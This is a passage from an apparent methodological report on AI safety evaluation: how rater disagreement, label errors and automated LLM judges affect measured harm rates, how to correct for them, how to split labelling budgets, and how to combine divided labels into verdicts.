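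A and C expect the same number of injuries and disagree only about the norm. A thinks adults may take that risk, while C thinks a chatbot shouldn't help them take it. Injury records can't settle this. Averaging their limits gives 1.25 percent, which neither of them proposed and which would allow the reply C wants to block. Someone has to choose a limit, and the disagreement shows who will be unhappy with it.

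Suppose the technician confirms that the steps work, and reliable records show that 1 percent of people who follow them get hurt. B and D would change their labels to "safe", but C would not. The vote would go from three to one for "unsafe" to three to one for "safe", although nobody's values had changed. A developer who kept only the original labels could easily think that the first majority shared a standard of safety.

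Labels in real datasets can mix facts and norms in the same way. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were. This rule is sensible for someone deciding which mushrooms to eat, but it may have mislabeled some edible mushrooms as poisonous, and later users can't undo it. A safety evaluation that counts "unsure" as "unsafe" has the same problem unless it keeps the original answers.

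Asking raters about facts instead of asking them to apply a rule can change the result. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it matched the description. So a developer who asks raters only about facts and then applies the rule automatically may count more violations than raters would if they applied the rule themselves.

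If a written policy already sets the acceptable risk, a rater's own limit shouldn't affect the label. C should apply the company's limit and raise any objection to it separately. Raters may still disagree about facts, forecasts, and what the policy means.

### Telling a view from noise

Suppose a rater marks the Mount Everest reply unsafe, although the gold label is "safe". A developer can have some confidence that this is the rater's view rather than a mistake if the rater gives the same label on seeing the reply again, the label fits a pattern in the rater's other labels, and the rater keeps it after a clear explanation of the task. Developers can check these conditions with repeat ratings, models of individual raters' rules, and test items.

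| Source of the label | Stable on repetition? | Follows a pattern in the content? | Survives explanation of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| The same click every time | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Misread instructions | Usually | Yes | No |
| A difference in values | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A false belief about the subject | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Having raters label the same item twice rules out most slips. A rater who slips at random on 15 percent of items with two possible labels would slip both times on the same item only about 2 percent of the time. The second rating should come long enough after the first for the rater to have forgotten it.

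For disagreement to count as information, a rater's labels should be stable and should also depend on the content, since someone who always clicks "unsafe" is perfectly stable. If a rater objects to friendly deflections of false claims, for example, that objection should predict their labels for similar replies they haven't seen yet. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But a rater who keeps blaming the chatbot for the user's behaviour is also systematic, so a learnable pattern isn't necessarily a legitimate view.

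Explaining the task helps to expose such misunderstandings, as long as the explanation doesn't give away the desired label. Telling raters to judge only the chatbot's reply clarifies the question. But if they are told that deflections count as safe, a rater who switches to "safe" might be following that rule without having changed their mind.

By these standards, Jafari and colleagues haven't yet shown that their psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because they held different clinical philosophies. Rater C's scores suggest a pattern, but the researchers didn't test whether it was stable or whether it would persist with a clearer rubric.

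A label can pass all three tests and still be mistaken. A rater who believed the Earth was flat might mark a chatbot's correction as misinformation this month and next, in every similar conversation, and after any explanation of the task. Evidence about the Earth shows that this rater is wrong, but it is harder to say what would show that a norm is mistaken. Someone may consistently see no harm in insults to one ethnic group. A developer who excludes that view has made a moral judgment, which cannot be replaced by measuring reliability.

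The majority can also be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater whose label is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the rater belongs to the community a message is about, they may understand it better than the rest of the panel, and the average may reflect the others' prejudice. Developers should therefore test majority labels the same way as dissenting ones, since most of a panel can misread the same instruction or share the same false belief.

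## How far can unreliable labels move a safety score, and how many raters does a stable one need?

A safety evaluation usually reduces its labels to a rate, such as the share of a model's responses that raters marked harmful. Raters' mistakes seldom cancel out in this rate, even over a thousand responses, because most responses are safe, and so raters have far more chances to flag a safe response than to miss a harmful one.

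Suppose 5 percent of a model's responses are harmful, and raters catch 80 percent of these but wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. A newer model produces harmful responses half as often.

| Per 1,000 responses | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 25 |
| Harmful and flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Safe but flagged | 95 | 97.5 |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 11.75% |

The older model's measured rate is almost three times its true rate, and fewer than a third of its flagged outputs are harmful. The developer has halved the true rate, but the measured rate falls by only 13 percent.

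With these error rates, misses and false flags balance only when a third of responses are harmful. Even then, the developer would have the right overall rate, but some individual responses would be mislabeled. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators, warns that an accurate overall rate can hide offsetting mistakes.

Harm rates as low as those in the example are common. Mishra and colleagues found rates from 1.5 percent for one Qwen model to an average of 5.55 percent for the Gemma family. The raters in the example would have reported about 11.1 and 13.9 percent, making the Gemma average look about a quarter higher than the Qwen rate when it was nearly four times as high.

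In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators judged 1,250 responses for each of four kinds of harm and found harm in 146 of those 5,000 judgments, or 2.9 percent. An automated grader missed more than half of the 146 (76) but wrongly flagged 233 others, so it would have reported a rate of 6.1 percent, about twice the annotators' figure.

Label errors also distort the scores of safety classifiers. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 50 harmful responses from the older model. Scored against the raters' labels, it would appear to catch only 40 of the 135 responses they labeled harmful, or 30 percent. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated medical diagnosis. When 10 percent of patients had a disease, even a few false positives among the labels could make a perfect diagnostic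 model seem to miss many cases.

### Working back to the true rate

A developer who knows how often raters make each kind of mistake can work backwards from the measured rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to the failure rates of language models:

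true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the older model this gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5 percent. For the newer one it gives 1.75 / 70, or 2.5 percent.

The correction is only as accurate as the developer's estimates of the error rates. If raters flag 10 percent of 200 responses known to be safe, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 6 to 14 percent. The older model's corrected rate would be about 10 percent at the bottom of that interval and slightly below zero at the top. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives a meaningless negative answer whenever the measured rate is lower than the false-flag rate. The result also becomes unstable when raters flag harmful responses only slightly more often than safe ones, because the formula's denominator is then close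 to zero.

A confidence interval for the corrected rate should therefore include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. It included this uncertainty by redrawing both the data and the error rates 10,000 times.

Developers may also want to measure the error rates once and reuse them for later models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the error rates stay the same from model to model. But nearly half of the errors Hu and colleagues examined involved educational or explanatory text, so a model that explains more could get more false flags. If the false-flag rate rose from 10 to 12 percent for the newer model in the example, its measured rate would be 13.7 percent, and it would look worse than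 the older model despite producing half as much harm.

A developer can avoid this assumption by having experts relabel a random tenth of the responses in every evaluation and counting each change ten times. In the example, experts would on average remove 9.5 false flags and add one missed response, which would lower the estimate from 135 harmful responses to 50. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this estimate to work out how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive raters.

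By their formula, the cheap labels in the example aren't worth collecting. The 100 expert labels alone would give a rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and combining them with the cheap labels in this way would raise it to 3.2 points. The error rises because the cheap raters disagree with the experts on 10.5 percent of responses, twice the share that is harmful.

### Whose label counts as true?

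A catch rate is the share of truly harmful responses that raters flag, so calculating one requires knowing which responses are truly harmful. A specialist can determine this for a response that contains working malware, but there may be no fact about whether the Mount Everest reply is harmful.

For contested cases, the correction still produces a number, but it only converts one group's rate into the other's and can't show which group is right. In DICES, the experts marked 50 percent of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd's majority vote marked 24 percent. If the experts are right, the crowd caught 40 percent of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the safe ones. Correcting the crowd's 24 percent then gives (24 − 8) / (40 − 8), or 50 percent. If the crowd is right instead, the same formula turns the experts' 50 percent into 24 percent.

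In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave. They distinguish the criterion an evaluation is meant to apply, which they call an "oracle", from the judge who stands in for it. When a company policy defines misbehaviour, the oracle could be an expert's ruling on that policy, but evaluators rarely have one for every response. A larger sample reduces the random variation in a success rate but doesn't bring the judge's standard closer to the intended one.

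Gold labels can't always fill this gap. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a substantial share of its safety classifier's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect gold labels. Error rates measured against such labels would be wrong too, and so would any score corrected with those rates. Hu and colleagues relied on one annotator for the reference labels of more than half of the responses. Two people labelled the others and settled their disagreements with two more reviewers.

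### More responses or more raters per response?

Developers have a limited budget for labels. They can spend it on more items (N) or more raters per item (K), and the two options reduce different kinds of error.

Evaluating more responses makes a safety score depend less on which ones happen to be included. With perfect labels, a developer would need about 900 responses from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the halving of harm in the example at the usual 5 percent significance level. With one label per response from the example's raters, the developer would need about 5,600 from each. Even then, the measured rates would be close to 13.5 and 11.75 percent, because adding responses doesn't remove the false flags.

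Adding more raters per response can remove these errors if the raters make mistakes independently. A majority vote of three would catch 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flag only 2.8 percent of safe ones, so the measured rates would fall to 7.1 and 5.0 percent. But if the same safe responses mislead every rater, the majority will still flag them.

With 1,000 labels per model, the developer can label 1,000 responses once or 333 responses three times, and the newer model has about an 88 percent chance of scoring better either way. Taking three labels per response mainly brings the published rates closer to the true rates.

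Raters also differ in strictness, and adding items does nothing about that if the same few people label all of them. When every rater scores every item, the variance of the overall average is:

item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divides the variance from each source by the number of conditions averaged, such as the number of raters or responses. Suppose the variance is 3 between responses, 1 between raters and 6 from the remaining variation in individual ratings. Three raters who each score the same 1,000 responses give an average with a variance of 0.338, of which 0.333 comes from the choice of raters. Thirty raters who each score the same 100 responses produce as many ratings, but the variance is only 0.065. If the same raters judge two models, their strictness largely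 cancels out of the comparison, although it still affects both published scores.

An evaluation that needs a dependable score for each response, perhaps to decide which responses to fix, needs more raters per response. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, calculates how many raters are needed for their average score to have a reliability of at least 0.75. The number is 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up, where r is the reliability of a single rater. This gives three raters if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.24, which is about the level of agreement in DICES.

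### Simulating the trade-off

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have used simulations to study how best to divide a budget between items and raters. They start with a dataset in which many people labelled each item and simulate two models that label the same items. Model A's labels follow the same pattern as the human ones, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B's are similar but include random errors. They then look for the smallest number of human labels with which a statistical test can detect that A is better.

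In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated numerical ratings and found that five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference in mean absolute error, which here is the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean.

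*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to study categorical labels and found that the best number of raters per item depended mostly on the measure. On DICES, accuracy, which compares the most common human label for each item with the model's most common label, needed 1,000 labels, with one per item. Total variation, which compares the full proportions of each label, needed 500 labels, with 80 per item. But with the same 500 labels, seven raters per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for total variation, so the case for very large panels depends partly on which statistical test the researcher uses.

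Both studies treated the labels on one item as unrelated to the labels on the next. In practice, a harsh rater is harsh on many items, so the labels contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated labels would. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a multi-level bootstrap, which resamples both conversations and raters. Each rater in the new sample keeps their own labels for every conversation in it. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that picks new raters for each conversation and so ignores their habits.

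The table shows the smallest budgets that gave a significant result when the researchers perturbed 30 percent of model B's labels. The mean absolute error here compares proportions of labels, much as total variation does. The toxicity data are social media comments that people rated in batches of 20, so the method that tracks raters resamples whole batches for these data.

| Data and method | Accuracy of the most common label | Mean absolute error |
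|---|---|---|
| DICES, tracking raters | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| DICES, ignoring rater habits | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 40 per item |
| Toxicity, tracking raters | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| Toxicity, ignoring rater habits | 500 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 9 per item |

Ignoring rater habits made results look more certain than they were. On the toxicity data, 500 labels seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy when the researchers ignored rater habits, but they needed 2,500 when they accounted for them. On DICES, they needed 5,000 labels either way, but the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 without rater habits and 0.045 with them. When the researchers perturbed only 20 percent of model B's labels, the accuracy difference on DICES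 was significant with 25,000 labels if they ignored rater habits, but still not significant with 50,000 if they accounted for them.

These budgets are rough because the researchers tried only nine sizes, and the next one below 5,000 was 2,500. Accuracy on DICES needed 1,000 labels in the 2025 study and 5,000 in the 2026 one. Rater habits can't explain the difference, since the newer study needed 5,000 even when it ignored those habits. A more likely reason is that the older study drew labels from a fitted distribution, while the newer one resampled the real labels.

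At 100 labels per item, 1,000 labels also cover only ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because model B's errors were spread randomly over all of them, but real models tend to fail on particular subjects. If 5 percent of a model's responses were harmful, a random sample of ten would contain no harmful responses 60 percent of the time, and in those cases adding raters could not reveal the problem.

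### The argument for labelling each item once

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that a developer who wants to know which of two classifiers is more accurate should usually spend the labeling budget on one label each for as many items as possible. The proof covers sufficiently large budgets, and a numerical search over billions of combinations found no exception for smaller ones.

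With a fixed number of labels, a developer can compare two classifiers more precisely by labeling each item once than by labeling a third as many items three times and taking the majority vote. Suppose each label is correct 80 percent of the time. A single label is right 60 percentage points more often than it is wrong, and a majority of three is right about 79 points more often. Voting therefore makes each item 1.32 times as informative about which classifier is better. But using a third as many items makes the random error in the average 1.73 times as large. Even with very inaccurate labels, three votes never make an item more than 1.5 times as informative, which is too little to offset the larger error.

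The 2025 simulations mostly agree with this result, because one or very few labels per item usually worked best for accuracy. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but they also advise adding items if the goal is only to match the majority vote. The toxicity data agree too, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because each comment had only about five raters, and when researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble the toxicity results.

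Dorner and Hardt studied a different question from the DICES simulations, which is why their result seems to conflict with the figure of 40 labels per item for accuracy. Their classifiers give one fixed answer to each item, whereas in the simulations K also sets how many labels each model gives. Suppose 70 percent of people would call a conversation safe. With one label each, a perfect model A would match the human label only 58 percent of the time, but with 40 each, both verdicts would almost always be "safe". Extra labels therefore make the simulated models more consistent as well as the human verdict, but they wouldn't do the same for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

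### When one label is enough

Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that the correct label is the one most of the rater population would choose, and that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Measuring how divided people are requires asking several of them about each response. Dorner and Hardt accept this, and recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample to find ambiguities in the task. They also make an exception for evaluations that need a precise error rate more than a ranking. This exception covers evaluations used to publish a harm rate or to check that a model stays under a launch threshold.

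The proof also assumes that a new, randomly chosen person labels each item. One employee labeling all 1,000 responses violates this assumption, even though each response has one label. If that person judges the user's message instead of the model's reply, a classifier with the same fault will look better than it is. Spreading the 1,000 labels over 100 people costs about the same and limits the effect of any one person's habits.

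The choice between adding raters and adding items also depends on what the items cost. Dorner and Hardt treat unlabelled items as nearly free, which is reasonable for social media comments but less so for red teaming, where professional testers may have to write every prompt. A developer with 726 such prompts, as in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, may find it much cheaper to add raters than to commission more prompts.

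### What an evaluation should publish

An evaluation should report the harm rate, the number of responses, how many people labelled each response, how many raters there were in total, how many responses each rater labelled and, if it compares two models, whether the same people judged both. Without the details about raters, a reader can't tell whether 1,000 labels came from one employee or 100 people, and so can't judge how stable the score is.

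Ideally, it would also publish every label with a code for the rater who gave it. Readers could then run the multi-level bootstrap or see how much the rate changes when they leave out one rater. In 2026, Pandita and colleagues found few datasets they could use because public benchmarks often omit these codes. Developers who can't release dangerous responses can still release the labels without the text.

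The confidence interval should account for the choice of raters as well as the choice of responses. An evaluation that corrects its rate can use the interval from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which also accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. The evaluation should report the counts behind those error rates, since a catch rate of 80 percent could mean 8 harmful responses out of 10 or 800 out of 1,000. It should also state who decided which responses were truly harmful, and give the uncorrected rate for readers who would have decided differently.

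## What does it show when an automated judge agrees with human raters?

Many evaluations use an automated judge the way Mishra and colleagues did. People label a small sample, and if the judge agrees with them well enough, the researchers use its labels for the rest. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) followed this procedure in *IndicSafe* to test ten language models in 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled all 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual people checked 3,000 of them, and kappa between GPT-4o and the people was about 0.64.

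This result means GPT-4o applied the instructions much as these people did, but both could still be wrong. The people's guidelines mirrored the judge's prompt, so they shared its flaws. For example, in both the guidelines and the prompt, an appropriate refusal counts as "safe", but "refusal" is also a separate label, so some of the disagreement may be about which label to use for a refusal rather than about safety.

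Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. In a separate check of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. If those 400 were typical, the published rate of unsafe responses, 18.7 percent, would be about 4.5 percentage points too low.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Since people don't agree perfectly with one another, a judge can't agree perfectly with all of them. Researchers therefore compare judge-human agreement with human-human agreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one, and the automated judge labelled the same 90. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three people and two automated judges scored 80 samples of models' reasoning and final responses.

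| Study | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafe* | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final responses | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning | 0.71 | 0.62 |

In *Chain of Risk*, the automated judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The researchers take this as support for using the judges as a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. But each sample got a separate score on each of 20 principles, from child safety to intellectual property. Raters could often agree just by recognising which subjects a response didn't touch, which is easier than judging harm, and this may account for part of the agreement.

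A judge can also exceed the agreement rate between human raters simply by siding with the majority. For example, this would happen if everyone agreed about 80 of 100 responses and people split 60 to 40 on each of the other 20.

| Who labels the responses | Agreement with one randomly chosen person | Agreement with the majority of a large panel |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that always sides with the majority | 92% | 100% |
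| A judge that guesses on the contested 20 | 90% | 90% |
| A judge that always sides with the minority | 88% | 80% |
| Another person | 90.4% | 92% |

The judge that follows the majority does better than a person on both measures. But if the dissenting 40 percent were specialists who had spotted a real danger, that judge would be wrong about all 20 contested responses, and the judge with the worst scores would be right about them.

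Measuring agreement with one person, the usual check, barely distinguishes these judges. Their agreement ranges only from 88 to 92 percent, and with 100 responses the margin of error is about six points. Comparing the judges with a panel's majority distinguishes them better, but still requires assuming the majority is correct.

### Close to the average, with a different standard

In *Annotation alignment*, an early comparison, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate 350 conversations from DICES and compared its ratings with the share of 112 people who called each one unsafe. When they reduced GPT-4's ratings to safe or unsafe, the correlation was 0.59, higher than about four-fifths of the individual raters achieved.

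The comparison may favor GPT-4 because it gave each conversation one overall rating, while the human raters answered a series of questions and so had more chances to mark a conversation unsafe by accident.

GPT-4 also disagreed with the majority in consistent ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot gave innocuous advice, such as recommending "open and honest communication" in a relationship. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people had called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot made a biased statement that people didn't consider harmful, or failed to condemn one by the user. GPT-4 was more permissive about advice and stricter about bias, so a developer who relied on it would have penalised different behaviour from what most raters objected to.

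When experts disagree, an automated judge's apparent accuracy depends on which expert it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians reviewed the same 50 answers. One considered 52 percent of them appropriate and the other 70 percent. All four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A validation that used only the more lenient clinician's ratings could have missed the judges' leniency.

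### High agreement with a low kappa

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as mental health counsellors and used GPT-4o mini to judge the conversations. The judge matched human annotators 78 to 87 percent of the time, which the paper describes as strong agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 64 to 81 percent agreement, so the judge improved on chance by much less than the raw percentages suggest.

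The judge's errors matter more in this study than in an ordinary benchmark because its verdicts also guide the search for failures. GPT-4o mini plays a client and revises its messages for up to five rounds, stopping once the judge reports significant harm. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one failure in five harmless attempts 41 percent of the time. The reported attack success rates, from 91 to almost 100 percent, could therefore include many more false alarms than a check on a fixed sample would suggest.

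### Disagreement between automated judges

A developer's choice of automated judge can change the result as much as its choice of human raters. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label *BeaverTails* responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them, even when both models came from the same family. The dataset's crowd workers disagreed about 18 percent of the time, so the models may not have agreed with each other much more than people did, although the crowd workers' figure covers all the dataset's subjects.

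*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on responses from models that could consult retrieved documents. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but their kappas with ShieldGemma were only 0.47 and 0.48. The three classifiers' overall rates looked similar, and differences appeared only when the results were broken down by subject.

| Subject | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
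|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 14.1% unsafe | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of these four policies is specifically about fraud, so its low rate for fraud probably reflects the scope of its rules more than an inability to recognise scams.

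Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe when at least two of the three classifiers flagged it. ShieldGemma almost never flagged responses about fraud, so in practice both LlamaGuard and WildGuard had to flag them. This made the rule stricter for some subjects than for others. The researchers found that broad trends were generally similar whichever classifier they used, so comparisons between test conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

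### What a panel of judges adds

Averaging several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The paper converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

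*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) evaluated responses to users showing signs of psychosis and found no gain from combining three LLM judges by majority vote. The vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best single judge had 0.75. The vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, which the overall figure does not show.

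These studies test whether a panel finds the correct label. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked instead whether a panel reproduces the spread of human opinion. For each item, they compared how 32 language models split across the labels with how a large group of people did. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would, on average, match the large group as closely as the models did.

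Suppose 70 percent of people label a comment acceptable and 30 percent label it toxic, but all 32 models on a panel label it acceptable. The panel is off by 0.3 on each label, so its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. One randomly chosen person has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and averaging the labels of n people divides that error by n. The panel is therefore equivalent to 0.42 / 0.18, or about 2.3 people. If all the models had labeled the comment toxic, the panel would have been equivalent to less than half a person.

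On 1,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people, the 32 models together were equivalent to 1.49 human raters. On three tests of how people interpret sentences, they were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 raters. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding more models would barely help, because on those three tests the 32 had already reached at least 94 percent of the limit for models like these.

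Choosing different models helped more. A panel of the five most accurate models was worth 1.18 people on the toxicity comments. Replacing up to two of them with individually less accurate models that made different errors raised this to about 1.52, slightly more than all 32 models together. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same comments, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

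The toxicity result is strong evidence against using a panel like this to estimate how divided people are, but it doesn't mean that two people could replace the panel for every purpose. A panel that always picked the majority label would be useful for enforcing a majority rule, even though it would make a 55-to-45 split look the same as complete agreement. The comments were also chosen to cover the whole range from widely accepted to widely condemned, so they probably included more contested cases than an ordinary sample would.

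### Agreement with different groups

Movva and colleagues compared how well GPT-4 matched ten groups of DICES raters defined by race and gender. They found no statistically significant differences, but the groups were too small to rule out meaningful ones. Individuals within a group often varied as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as the whole panel did. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

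*AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a model preserves the pattern of judgments that a pool of raters shares. Two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B all passed against the full pool of DICES raters. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx raters. With 13 groups tested, a model could easily fail in one by chance, and because the three models make similar errors, their failures are not independent evidence. Still, the result shows that passing against the full pool doesn't guarantee passing within each group.

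*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that judges given no demographic information tended to align with White, college-educated annotators. Telling a judge to adopt a demographic profile had little effect on average, because it increased alignment with some groups and reduced it with others, especially minority groups. Developers therefore can't assume that such a prompt will make a judge represent a group whose views are missing.

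A model's agreement with human raters may also depend on where the raters are from. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people in 21 countries whose ratings Davani and colleagues had collected. On three other datasets, the models aligned least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On Davani and colleagues' data, the closest groups varied from model to model, so the ranking of groups depends partly on the material.

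### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Developers sometimes run a judge several times and treat identical answers as a sign of quality. Repeated runs measure what Krippendorff called stability, not whether people would give the same answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score the quality of 300 responses three times each. Nine people scored the same responses.

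| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score, out of 100 | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, because the nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Stronger judges would probably do better. The study measured general quality rather than harm, but the same distinction applies to safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, and concluded that they "do not share a common definition of safety".

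Repeating an identical prompt is also an easy test to pass, because many evaluations, including *IndicSafe*, set the judge's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero, so the judge is likely to repeat its answer whatever the answer's quality. A harder test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the possible answers. When Li, Yu and Li did this, some of the models' labels changed.

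### What a validation should report

A validation of an automated judge should report, for each category, how well people agree with each other on the same items the judge labelled. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o's kappa with people fell from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts, and from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. But they give only one overall figure for agreement between people. If people's kappa with each other on the tricky prompts was also about 0.56, the judge did as well as could be expected, but if it was 0.75, the judge did worse than people did.

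Agreement on borderline items needs to be reported separately, because a random sample may contain too few of them to affect the overall figure. Agreement can also depend heavily on what the raters are asked. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions on three scales. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. On the other two scales, which were more subjective, it was only 58 and 66 percent as high. A developer who validated a judge only on answer quality would have had too much confidence in its subjective ratings.

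The form of the question affects these results too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item may have several correct ratings, and that the way researchers collect ratings can distort a validation. If a rater thinks both "safe" and "unsafe" are defensible for the Mount Everest reply but has to pick one, a judge that picks the other will count as wrong. Letting raters select every label they consider reasonable would separate these cases from real errors.

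Results by rater group should include the number of people in each group and a confidence interval, since Movva and colleagues couldn't determine whether agreement differed between groups even with 112 raters. The validation should also report how many harmful responses the judge missed and how many safe ones it flagged, measured against each group's labels and the majority's. A judge might agree equally often with two groups but miss responses that one considers harmful and flag responses that the other considers safe, and a single agreement figure would hide this difference.

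## How can an evaluation keep disagreement and still reach a decision?

Suppose 100 people from two groups, such as two countries or lay people and clinicians, rate one chatbot response. In Group A, 14 of the 70 raters call it unsafe, and in Group B, 21 of the 30 do. An evaluation can keep all 100 labels, but the developer still has to count the response as safe or unsafe, and that verdict depends on the rule for combining the labels.

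| Rule | Share saying "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all raters | 35 of 100, or 35% | Safe |
| Majority, with equal weight for each group | (20% + 70%) / 2 = 45% | Safe |
| Majority of the most concerned group | 70% | Unsafe |
| Trigger at 20 percent of all raters | 35% | Unsafe |

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, so it favours whichever group the developer recruited more of. If the panel had 30 people from group A and 70 from group B, with the same opinions, 55 percent would call the response unsafe and the verdict would flip. A developer who uses a majority vote is therefore assuming that the panel resembles the people whose views ought to count. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority called safe. This was less true of women, White raters, Gen Z raters and people with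 degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories.

Equal weighting gives each group the same influence regardless of its size, so raters in smaller groups count for more. Here, each group B rater counts 2.3 times as much as each group A rater. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting group A into two equally lenient halves would lower the result from 45 to 37 percent without any change in the ratings.

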